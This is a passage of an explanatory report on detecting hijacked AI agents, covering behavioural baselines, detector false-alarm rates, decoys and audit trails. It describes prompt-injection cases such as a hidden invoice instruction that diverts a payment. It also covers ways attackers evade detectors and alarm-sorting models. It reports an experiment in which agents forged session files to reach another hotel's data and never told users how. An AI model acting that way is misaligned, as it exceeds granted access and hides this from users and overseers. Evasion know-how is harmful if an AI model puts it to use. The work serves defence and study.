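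A new agent has no history, but the operator can create one, as Forrest and colleagues did with artificial messages and Liu and colleagues with invented symptoms. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running an agent many times on the same task while keeping the model, settings, tools and initial memory fixed. The differences between runs show how much the agent varies when nothing is wrong. Test tasks reflect what the operator expects users to ask, so the baseline will need correction once real requests arrive.

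The operator can also borrow from similar agents. Ghantasala and colleagues blend a new user's average with the average for the user's role:

$$\tilde b = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,b_{\text{own}}+\frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,b_{\text{group}}.$$

Suppose a new agent has completed 20 tasks and read an average of six records per task, while similar agents average four. If the operator sets *κ* to 100 tasks, the blended average is about 4.3, and it moves towards the agent's own average as the agent completes more tasks. The design also switches off first-seen alarms until there is enough history. This prevents many false alarms in the first days, but an attack during that period may go unnoticed.

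Open-ended tasks are harder because a general office assistant may do something new every day for years, so a longer observation period alone does not solve the problem. Sequeira and colleagues limit their method to agents built for a specific use, arguing that most deployed agents need only a limited set of functions. An operator can similarly replace one general assistant with several narrow agents, each with its own tools and baseline. Skynet's multiple modes help if the tasks vary but fall into recognisable groups.

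Where no regular pattern exists, the operator can write down what the agent may do. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a "behavioural envelope", a machine-readable specification of permitted behaviour that the surrounding software enforces. They pair it with a list of the application's agents, tools, data sources and points where a person must give approval. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar profile to examine completed runs. The profile covers the agent's purpose, its authorised workflows, the tool results it may trust and the permitted sources of particular arguments.

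A written profile works from the first day, and because it isn't learned from past data, it can't include an earlier attack as normal behaviour. It also requires the operator to decide in advance what the agent may do at an outsider's request. If the only rule is that the agent may pay invoices, a payment diverted to an attacker's account complies with the profile. A rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register would catch that payment.

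### Changes of model, prompt or tools

Operators change agents often. A new model may read more records for the same task, and a revised prompt may change the order of the agent's tool calls. The old baseline then produces false alarms, or it becomes too loose if the new version does less.

Suppose the hospital flags any task that reads more than 8.5 records, which is three standard deviations above the average of 4. A new model reads 5.1 records on average, with the same spread. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, the share of harmless tasks above the limit rises from about 0.13% to 1.2%, nearly nine times as many false alarms. Staff may suspect an attack or, worse, learn to ignore the alarm.

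The remedy is to rerun a fixed set of test tasks after every change. Forrest and colleagues did this for each operating system version and sendmail configuration. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) adds a criterion for judging the results. The operator first runs the old version repeatedly to measure its ordinary variation, then checks whether the new version differs by more than that. In the hospital example, the old model's average over 100 tasks would usually fall between 3.7 and 4.3. An average of 5.1 is well outside this range, so the hospital needs a new baseline for that feature. Operators who rent a model from a supplier should ask for notice of changes so that they know when to repeat the tests.

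New tools can also make a detector less reliable. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned to use them. Once about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, a detector that also counted the calls to each tool was no better than one that used only the ten general features. When every tool was unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate of one sequence model rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept that rate between about 5% and 7%, although the detector still became worse at separating attacks from harmless runs. This remedy takes little effort, and an operator that expects to add tools could ask its supplier whether the detector was trained this way.

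### Shared accounts and agents hosted by a vendor

If several agents share an account, their activity merges into one profile. Suppose two agents do equal numbers of tasks under the same token, one reading about 4 records per task and the other about 40. The combined average is 22 and the standard deviation is about 18. If an attacker makes the first agent read 40 records in a task, the deviation score is only 1, whereas it would be 24 against that agent's own baseline.

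Errico and colleagues, who work at security and compliance vendors, propose a separate login for each user and a central gateway for all tool calls. Baselines also require a separate identity for each agent. Until every tool supports this, the gateway can attach the agent's name and a task number to each call, which would at least let the operator separate the records.

A vendor that hosts an agent may keep the prompts and reasoning secret, which makes some detection methods unusable. MindGuard, for example, needs access to the model's internal attention weights, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026). Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to use only what passes through the gateway because operators often cannot see inside an agent.

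A gateway helps only if the agent's calls pass through it. When a hosted agent reads records that the vendor also stores, the whole task may run on the vendor's computers. The operator can then get the traces only by requiring them in the contract.

### Attacks hidden in the training data

A baseline built from real activity may include attacks that nobody noticed, and how much they distort it depends on the method. Suppose a hospital builds its baseline from 100 tasks, and in 10 of them an attacker made the agent read 40 records. The average number of records read per task rises from 4 to 7.6, and the standard deviation from 1.5 to about 10.9. The next theft of 40 records is then just under 3 standard deviations above the average and may fall below the alert threshold.

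The median is much more resistant to outliers. Ghantasala and colleagues use it to compare users with their peers, and they replace the standard deviation with the typical distance from the median. With these measures, the next theft would still score above 20.

First-seen detectors are more fragile, because a single attack in the training data makes the same action familiar afterwards. TraceAegis has a similar weakness in its structural check. Liu and colleagues designed the levels so that new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them. If a hijacked run gets into the normal traces, later clean runs will not correct the mistake, so the operator would have to delete the trace and rebuild the baseline. The instruction to drop outliers gives some protection, but only to the rules about meaning.

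A run can succeed and still include abnormal activity. *AgentSpy* found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of runs that passed all their tests. Ghantasala and colleagues recommend keeping flagged events out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them, then returning only the harmless ones. This cannot remove attacks that were never flagged. To guard against those, an operator can start the baseline with test tasks run in an isolated environment, where no outsider can supply text, and have a person review a sample of live traces before adding them. A patient attacker might also try to stay within the normal range, which is a problem of detector accuracy.

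### No shared reference data

A hospital without enough traces of its own may not be able to substitute public ones. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a public set of 12,536 artificial traces from five fields, including banking and medicine. They tested the detectors on AgentDojo, another public set that includes banking tasks, and none did better than chance at ranking hijacked runs above harmless ones. All five designs did much better when trained on part of AgentDojo and tested on the rest.

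One explanation is that the detectors had learned how each set was made. In AgentDojo, five fixed pieces of attack text appear in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector can do very well by recognising that text without learning anything about the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues claim that a Skynet detector trained in one deployment can work in others without retraining on each platform's record format. Abbasi and colleagues did not test Skynet, but their results are a good reason for operators to check the claim on their own deployments before relying on it.

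Operators can still use shared data to test whether a detector's software works and to compare detectors. But the baseline and the threshold have to come from the operator's own agent. Hospitals that use the same vendor's agent with the same tools are the most likely candidates for pooling traces, if they can remove patient information.

An operator that cannot collect enough data for a baseline can use a monitor that doesn't need one. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions from Meta that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. They had not trained it on either set, but it separated hijacked from harmless runs in AgentDojo far better than the transferred detectors did. However, Meta had already evaluated the instructions on AgentDojo. Such a monitor compares each action with the current request rather than the agent's past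 behaviour, so it can work on an agent's first day.

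## How accurate are the detectors, and how many false alarms do they raise?

In their developers' own tests, the better detectors catch roughly 70–96% of harmful runs and raise false alarms on about 3–12% of harmless ones. A bank's agent may complete thousands of ordinary tasks for every hijacked one, in which case nearly all the alarms would be false. The same false-alarm rates might be tolerable if attacks were common.

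### TraceAegis on the clinic and purchasing agents

Liu and colleagues summarise TraceAegis's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate *R* with the precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model that checks a trace's meaning, TraceAegis scored as follows:

| | Clinic agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.932 |
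| Precision | 0.967 | 0.930 |
| Detection rate | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Abnormal traces caught, unfamiliar sequence | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Abnormal traces caught, familiar sequence | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| False alarms (derived) | About 10 of 300 | About 21 of 300 |

The figures above come from the paper's results tables. Its introduction appears to swap the two scenarios, giving 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement.

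The false-alarm rates in the last row are calculated, because the paper doesn't report them. In the clinic, TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal traces. If these made up 96.7% of its alarms, it raised about 299 alarms, of which 10 were false. The reported accuracy (the share of all traces it classified correctly) matches these counts only if the test used 300 harmless traces rather than all 1,300. In that case, the false-alarm rate is about 3.3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing.

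The baseline helps. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 77.7% of the clinic's abnormal traces and raised about 15 false alarms. The results also depend on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis still caught 93.3% of the clinic's abnormal traces but flagged about 108 of the 300 harmless ones. An operator that switches to a cheaper model therefore has to test the detector again.

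Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal red team (staff who attack their own company's systems as a test) targeted an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, a detection rate of 94.3%, which the paper mislabels as accuracy. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so readers can't tell how much work the detector would have made for the company's staff.

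### The two-stage auditor

TraceAegis suits agents with a fixed workflow. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a detector for more varied office work. Simple rules first select pending actions that could do harm, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive. A language model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) then reads the trace up to that point and rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The detector flags the run after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones.

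They compared this with having the model check every action:

| | Every action | Selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 81.5% (66 of 81) | 72.8% (59 of 81) |
| False-alarm rate | 11.8% (8 of 68) | 5.9% (4 of 68) |
| Model checks per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The two-stage version halved the false alarms but missed more of the harmful runs. It also used 69% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which largely determine the cost.

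The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it was higher, at 24.2% (8 of 33), on a separate validation set that the auditor had also not been tuned on. Zhang, Yang and Xu explain that this set contained harmless runs that repeatedly looked suspicious to the model. An operator whose agent often does such work should expect a rate closer to 24.2%.

Another weakness is that the detection rate depends partly on a safety filter that the model's supplier could change at any time. In 14 of the 59 detections, the model never gave a verdict because the filter refused to process the trace. The test counted each refusal as an alarm, which is sensible, since only one harmless run triggered a refusal. Without the refusals, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%.

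The test used OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks in which harm can come from a user's malicious request or an agent's carelessness as well as from hijacking. Zhang, Yang and Xu excluded runs in which the agent attempted harm without completing it, and runs on which the benchmark's two labelling methods disagreed. The remaining cases were probably clearer than many that an operator would see.

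### When nearly every run is harmless

Suppose a share *p* of all runs is compromised. If TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

A bank's agent might do 10,000 runs a day, one of them compromised. If the two-stage auditor performed as it did in the test, it would detect the compromised run 73% of the time and raise about 590 false alarms a day. About one alarm in 810 would be real. Checking each alarm for five minutes would take 49 staff hours a day.

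For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, roughly 800 times lower than in the test. Raising the detection rate would barely help, because even if the auditor caught every compromised run, only about one alarm in 590 would be real.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. In the journal version, Axelsson added that the rate needed may in some cases be too low to achieve.

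The same calculation for other detectors gives similar results. The table includes Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor, which Abbasi and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on both public sets of traces, AgentDojo and AgentDrift.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 330 | 1 in 350 |
| AlignmentCheck, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 380 | 1 in 430 |
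| TraceAegis, purchasing | 93.3% | 7.0% | 700 | 1 in 750 |
| Two-stage auditor | 72.8% | 5.9% | 590 | 1 in 810 |
| Auditor checking every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 1,180 | 1 in 1,450 |
| AlignmentCheck, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 3,130 | 1 in 3,600 |

Each detector was tested on different traces, so these figures are not a fair ranking. AlignmentCheck, using the same model in both of its rows, raised eight times as many false alarms on one set of traces as on the other.

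The figure of one compromised run in 10,000 is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real share. If it were one in 100, about one in nine of the two-stage auditor's alarms would be real, and staff could probably cope with them. Published tests usually include a much higher share of attacks than that. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the test runs. None of the evaluations varied this share.

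Abbasi and colleagues then measured the effect of rarer attacks. One of their detectors ranked a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random harmless one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks, it still raised about 12 false alarms for every real one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, but 38.7% of harmless runs that were harder to tell from attacks.

Long queues of false alarms may also make reviewers worse at their job. Hyrax, a website, describes a test of people who had to approve an agent's commands. They stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approving commands differs from investigating alarms, but someone who has just dismissed several hundred alarms may well dismiss the next one too.

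### Combining signals

Raising the alarm threshold removes the false alarms that a detector is least sure about, but detectors are often confident in their false alarms. In one test, DriftNet, a neural network that reads whole traces, raised 14 false alarms and gave 12 of them a probability of compromise above 99% (*DriftNet*, 2026). Some came from agents that had opened unfamiliar websites for good reasons, and others from routine maintenance that looked like the aftermath of an attack.

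A second, different source of evidence can help more. The two-stage auditor flags 72.8% of harmful runs and 5.9% of harmless ones, so an alarm is about 12 times as likely in a harmful run. If one run in 10,000 is compromised, the combined evidence has to be about 10,000 times as likely in a compromised run as in an uncompromised one for an alarm to have an even chance of being real. Four independent detectors of this quality would be enough if all four raised the alarm, since 12.3⁴ is about 23,000, but all four would do so in only 28% of compromised runs. They would also not be fully independent, because an odd but harmless task can set off several detectors at once.

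Requiring every detector to agree is therefore too strict. A common alternative adds up evidence gradually. Each signal has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and raises the current risk *r* to

$$r' = 1-(1-r)(1-w).$$

Suppose a payment goes to an account the agent has never paid (weight 0.4), and the account number came from an email (weight 0.6). The combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. With a threshold of 0.7, neither signal would raise an alarm by itself, but the two together would.

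Canale tested this formula in the simulated company described earlier. The formula found 62% of the attacks but raised 290 false alarms a day. When Canale gave less weight to signals that fire often, the detection rate stayed the same and false alarms fell to 30 a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, linking related accounts, devices and services raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several kinds of system.

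These are best-case results for ordinary intrusions, not hijacked agents, and the simulated company recorded every link between its systems. On a real set of login records, Canale's detectors found the attackers only once within the same limit. In the simulation, one detector found about half as many attacks within the limit when the company was ten times larger.

A language model can also sort the alarms before staff see them, but it may discard real ones. In Canale's tests, models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also discarded every alarm for 31–44% of the detected attacks. Canale then sent the riskiest alarms directly to staff and restricted which of the others the model could close. With those limits, the model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision in one set of simulations and four of 23 in another.

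Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in the action classifier of Claude Code's auto mode, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents as an alternative to approving each command by hand. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage falsely flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and a second stage cut this to 0.4%. However, the share of harmful actions the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where agents had overstepped their task. The 0.4% is a rate per call. If false alarms were independent, about 4% of harmless runs with ten calls would contain one, so the rate per run may be close to the other detectors' rates.

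### Looking first where the harm would be greatest

A team that can investigate 20 alarms a day would reach only 3% of the two-stage auditor's alarms. It can do better than picking them at random by starting with the alarms where a real attack would do the most harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale for this, which the company applied to sessions its safety systems had flagged. A fully reversible change to local files scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. A hospital might put a changed medication order or an export of records near the top, and a draft letter near the bottom.

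An operator can go further and run the detector only on tasks that could do serious harm. Suppose 200 of the bank's 10,000 daily runs, including the compromised one, pay a new account or send data outside the bank. At the same error rates, the auditor would raise about 12 false alarms a day, and one alarm in 17 would be real. These figures are probably too optimistic, because harmless payments to new accounts look more like attacks than other harmless work does. Even if their false-alarm rate were three times higher, the bank would have only about 35 false alarms a day.

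The first-stage rules may misjudge which actions are serious. Zhang, Yang and Xu examined ten harmful runs that the auditor caught only when it checked every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by number without the button's text. Another was the agent's final report, which no rule covered. The rules would also have missed the attack on Bunq's assistant, because the only harmful step was the reply.

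### Decoy records

A decoy has no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to Lance Spitzner's work on fake accounts, files, credentials and database records. A hospital could add an invented patient to its record system and raise an alarm whenever an account opens that patient's file. An agent preparing tomorrow's clinic list would have no reason to open the file, but an agent following an instruction to export every record on the ward would open it.

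*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) places the decoys inside the agent. The system adds three fake tools to the agent's list, plants five fake credentials and checks the arguments of real tool calls against a list of approved values. It caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs. Rassul and Rashid also report catching all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but that figure is hard to interpret because a comparison elsewhere in the paper lists no successful attacks on that model in 512 runs.

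The decoys raised only some of the alarms. On GPT-4o-mini, the list of approved values raised 120 and the fake tools raised 15. The fake credentials raised none in the standard tests, because the agents never looked in the places that held them. The list would also be more useful than the decoys for the cleaning company's invoice, provided it held only the account numbers in the bank's supplier register.

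The false-alarm result is good but less precise than it seems. Rassul and Rashid put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 0.79%, or 79 false alarms a day in the bank example. But that limit is based on 485 runs, which were 97 tasks repeated five times each. If each task is counted once, the same method gives a limit of 3.8%.

Decoys also have practical drawbacks. A backup, search or monthly report may open the invented patient's record for legitimate reasons, so the hospital has to exempt those jobs or expect false alarms from them. It must also keep the fake record out of its statistics and away from clinicians. A decoy can't reveal an attack that never touches it, and Rassul and Rashid concede that an attack using approved tools and recipients would get past all three of their checks. It is also unclear how much decoys add to other protections. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few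 studies of decoys against AI attackers compare them with a system that has the same protections but no decoys.

### Attackers who imitate normal behaviour

An attacker who knows roughly what an agent does every day can ask it for something similar, which lowers the detection rate of any method that looks for unusual behaviour. In some attacks, staying close to the agent's normal behaviour also limits the damage. If a hospital's agent normally reads four records per task, an attacker who stays at that level needs 100 tasks to obtain 400 records, and each task is another chance to be noticed. This limit doesn't apply to a diverted payment, because the attacker needs only one payment that looks ordinary.

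Fixed test sets don't measure how well a detector works against attackers who adapt to it. Their attacks were written before the detector existed or without regard to it, whereas a real attacker can change tactics after a failure. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations, and only one, of a detector called Praetor, included such attackers.

Abbasi and colleagues changed one superficial feature that an outsider could control in the attacked traces. One detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and another's fell from 68.2% to zero. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have steered an agent, so the result shows how fragile the detectors were but not how often real attackers would escape detection.

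Canale let a simulated attacker see how an alarm-sorting language model judged each attempt, then try again. A small model wrongly dismissed 22% of the attacks on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. A stronger model, Gemini 4, dismissed 17% on the first attempt, and the total was still 17% after four. Using a better model therefore helped, and hiding from the attacker whether an attempt had raised an alarm would also help.

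### How an operator can test its own detection

An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate from live runs by dividing the number of alarms that staff investigate and dismiss by the total number of runs. This works because nearly all runs are harmless. The detection rate is harder to estimate because the operator doesn't know about the attacks it missed, so it has to stage attacks to measure it.

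The safest place to test a detector is a copy of the agent with the same tools, but with invented patients and test accounts owned by the bank. Testers put instructions in a document the agent will read, then record whether the agent follows them and whether anyone notices. Current models may ignore so many of these instructions that few hijackings are left to detect. Fewer than 1% of the attacks in Rassul and Rashid's second set succeeded. Testers can instead insert the harmful tool call themselves at a chosen step. The action is then realistic, but the rest of the trace may look less natural than in a real hijacking.

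Each staged attack needs a harmless counterpart. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) paired every harmful run of a coding agent with a harmless run of the same task, so that a detector could not score well just by recognising the task. A bank should also include difficult harmless cases, such as a supplier that really has changed its account.

An evaluation should also withhold some attack types from whoever tunes the detector. When Canale tested rules on attack types not used to tune them, the detection rate fell from 85% to 22%.

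Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If staff notice 18 of 20 staged attacks, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 70–97%. For the two-stage auditor's four false alarms in 68 harmless runs, the interval is about 2–14%, or 230 to 1,420 false alarms a day in the bank example. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.007%, an operator would need more than 40,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, which would take a little over four days at 10,000 runs a day.

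Alarm timing should be measured separately from the detection rate, because an alarm in a harmful run may have nothing to do with the harm. Felicia and colleagues tested a detector that uses 847 text patterns, and it flagged 86% of harmful runs. Only 23% of those alarms came at the first harmful step or within the next three, about what random timing would achieve. On average, the detector fired five steps before the first harmful step. A language model acting as judge flagged 95% of harmful runs, and 89% of its alarms came within the same four-step window.

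An operator's time to detect should include the time an alarm spends in a queue. Staff who handle alarms should not know which attacks are staged, or they will respond faster than usual. The results should also include the attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose a bank's staff learn of 12 out of 20 staged payments within an hour and three more the next day, but never notice the other five. An average detection time for the 15 they found would leave out the five they missed. If the bank holds first payments to new recipients for four hours, the important figure is the 12 out of 20 that staff would have stopped in time.

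## What must an audit trail record to show that an agent was compromised?

An audit trail is a protected record that lets someone reconstruct what an agent read, what it then did, and on whose authority it acted. To show a compromise, the trail has to connect an outsider's text to an action that neither the operator nor the user asked for, but most logs record the action without the text.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people responsible for them, including approvals and waivers. For example, if a bank lets its agent make payments under €20,000 without a second approver, an investigator will want to know who granted that waiver and for which version of the agent.

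### The questions an investigator asks

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. For a suspected compromise, these lead to more specific questions:

- Which agent acted, and which versions of its model, instructions and tool descriptions was it using?
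- Who had asked it to do the task?
- Which permission did it use?
- What had it read by then, including notes from earlier tasks?
- Which arguments did it send to the tool?
- What did the tool return?

A log can record an action without the detail needed to answer these questions. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, the log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned. A hospital auditor with such a log couldn't tell whether the agent had fetched one patient's record or the whole ward's.

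A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. In Nian and colleagues' scheme, a check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. For example, a bank may require account numbers to come from the supplier register. If the log doesn't record where account numbers came from, every check of that rule is inconclusive, no matter how many payments the bank logs or how detailed the other fields are.

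The trail should include failed attempts too. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the sent email would not show that the agent had first tried to send something else. The trail also needs an explicit entry when a step did not take place. Otherwise, a missing approval record could mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody logged the approval.

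### One payment, recorded twice

Take the cleaning company's June invoice again, with its hidden instruction to pay a different account. An ordinary application log might contain this line:

`2026-06-30T10:42:07Z INFO payments POST /payments 201 client=supplier-agent amount=18400.00 id=P-48213 312ms`

The line shows that the payment service accepted a request from the supplier-payments agent, created payment P-48213 and took 312 milliseconds. That is enough for an engineer who wants to keep the service running. The table below gives a fuller record of the same payment. It uses hashes, which are short codes that software computes from data. If the data changes, its hash changes too.

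| Question | Audit record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Which step? | Task 7731, step 6, 30 June 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Time only |
| Which agent? | Supplier-payments agent 4.2; model version; hashes of its instructions and tool descriptions, with stored copies | Name only |
| For whom? | A named clerk, who wrote "Pay the cleaning company's June invoice" at 10:39 | No |
| Under which permission? | Token T-118, for supplier payments under €20,000; no second approver, under an exemption the head of payments granted on 3 March | No |
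| After reading what? | Supplier register entry 562; invoice emailed from outside the bank on 29 June; hash and encrypted copy of each; no stored notes | No |
| With which arguments? | Recipient: the cleaning company; full account number, ending 4471; €18,400 | Amount only |
| **Where did the account number come from?** | **The emailed invoice; the register has a different number** | **No** |
| Which checks ran? | Permission check passed; injection filter raised no alarm; nobody had set up a comparison with the register | No |
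| With what result? | Payment accepted as P-48213; full reply from the payment service | Status and payment number |
| What came before? | Hash of the record for step 5 | No |

The bold row shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the agent was compromised. The company might have printed a new account number on its invoice and forgotten to tell the bank. An investigator has to read the invoice as the agent received it to find out, so the record includes a copy. A record for a prescription change would have the same rows, with the patient, drug and dose as the arguments and perhaps a referral letter as the source of the dose.

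The software around the model should fill in the bold row, because text the agent reads can contain false claims about its own origin. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The paper recommends that the software label each result when the tool returns it and ignore any claims about origin in the text. The software can then trace an account number by searching the labelled documents for the same digits. Values that the model rewrites remain a problem, as when it turns "half a gram" in a letter into 500 mg in an order.

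### What thinner logs miss

Shah and Kathrotia of Google argue that many failures happen while information moves between an agent's context window, its memory and the outside world. Logs of prompts and tool calls miss much of this. For example, when a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. In one set of tests they cite, such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set.

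An investigator can tell some mistakes from compromises only if the trail shows what the summary left out. For example, if a clerk told the agent to pay nothing over €10,000 this week and the summary dropped that instruction, the agent could make a larger payment without any outsider being involved.

Shah and Kathrotia wrote software that records eight kinds of transfer, including reading a document, writing to memory, summarising and calling a tool. They tested it on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults, such as a false source label, a lost user constraint or an approval the agent used twice.

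| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs where it located the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry, a common tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Records of all eight transfers | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links that show which piece of content came from which, the full log was enough to locate the cause in only 48.3% of faulty runs.

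These results show what each log can contain better than they predict how well it would work against real attacks. Shah and Kathrotia both planted the faults and chose the log fields, so the full log was almost certain to do well. Many of the faults happened outside tool calls, so a log of tool calls could hardly show them. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true rate could still be about 2.5%, or 250 false alarms a day for the bank agent that does 10,000 runs a day.

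### The three kinds of event in AgentTrace

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, offer a scheme for organising such records. Their software wraps the functions of an agent written in Python, so that each one writes log entries when it runs, without changes to the agent's own code. It sorts events into three kinds, which they call surfaces:

- **Operational events** cover the agent's own steps. The software writes one entry when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails, with the function's name, its duration and summaries of its arguments and result.
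- **Cognitive events** cover the model's text: the prompt, the answer and any reasoning, plan or reflection that the software can extract. It finds these by looking for markers that set the reasoning apart from the answer.
- **Contextual events** cover exchanges with outside resources, such as web services, databases and files. An entry for a database query includes the structure of the query and the number of rows it returned.

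Every event also has a unique identifier, an exact time and the number of the task it belongs to. In the invoice example, the operational events would show that the payment function ran, the cognitive events would contain whatever the model wrote about the invoice, and the contextual events would show the agent fetching the invoice and contacting the payment service. These events share a task number, so an investigator can read them as one sequence.

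Used as described, AgentTrace would still leave gaps in the payment record. Its common fields name the agent but not the user or the permission. A summary of the arguments may also drop the account number, the most important detail here. If logging fails, the agent keeps running. That is sensible for a debugging tool, but it means that a payment can go through without a complete record. A bank might prefer to stop payments while logging is down. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the extra load on the agent as minimal but report no measurements.

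### Why stated reasons do not prove a cause

The same model produces the reasoning in a cognitive event and the tool call, working from the same context window, so a hidden instruction that influenced the call may also have influenced the reasoning. The log therefore proves that the model wrote "the supplier has changed its account", but not that this thought led to the payment. To test what caused the payment, investigators would have to compare, after an alarm, what the agent does with and without the invoice.

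An agent's own account can leave out how it got its data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each hotel-booking agent had a task for one hotel and a credential that covered three. In one version, the tool had no setting for choosing a hotel and took the choice from a session file instead. In 56 trials of this version, the user also asked for figures from another of the three hotels. In 12 of those trials, the agent used a command shell to forge or edit the session file and got the other hotel's data. None of the 12 told the user how.

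In other trials, the agents' stated reasons would have led an investigator straight to the injected text. Some agents that had followed an injected order cited it as their authority, and one labelled the extra figures "Per Corporate audit mode requirements".

Designers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) record the action the model proposed but leave out its reasoning, because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private data or trade secrets, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. Zhang, Yang and Xu, whose two-stage auditor uses the AgentTrace scheme, keep the reasoning but warn that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

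Reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well its written reasoning can be monitored. This could be a serious loss for an operator that relies on reasoning in place of sources and arguments, though it matters little to one that uses reasoning only for leads.

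### Records that name the wrong party

The hotel experiment also produced false entries in the tool server's log. The session files for all the trials were in one folder, and some agents called the server with another trial's file. The server took the caller's name from the file, so it recorded those calls under the wrong trial. As a result, one agent that had stayed within its limits appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction and leaked data. Baig and colleagues found the error by comparing the times of the calls, because each trial's genuine calls fell within a few minutes of one another.

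Most production logs are organised by credential, so they record the credential's owner as the actor even when someone else is using it. A log can reduce the risk of misattribution by also recording facts that don't come from the credential, such as the machine that made the call and the task number that the host assigned.

The researchers' first attempt to detect the 12 forgeries failed for a related reason. They looked for calls that used an unfamiliar session file and found only five. In the other seven trials, the agent had edited its own session file without changing the file's name or location. The researchers found all 12 when they checked which hotel was in force at each call. A trail should therefore record what a permission allowed at the time of each call, as well as the permission's name.

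The forgeries were possible because the session file was plain text that the agent could edit. The company's live system uses digitally signed tokens, which an agent can't alter without invalidating them, although someone could still use a stolen one. That system's log records which database tables each query touched but not the filters the query applied, so a query about the wrong hotel looks the same as a query about the right one if the user has access to both. A hospital log with the same gap would show that an agent had read the medication table, but not that it had read patient B's entry during a task about patient A.

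### Transcripts that the agent can rewrite

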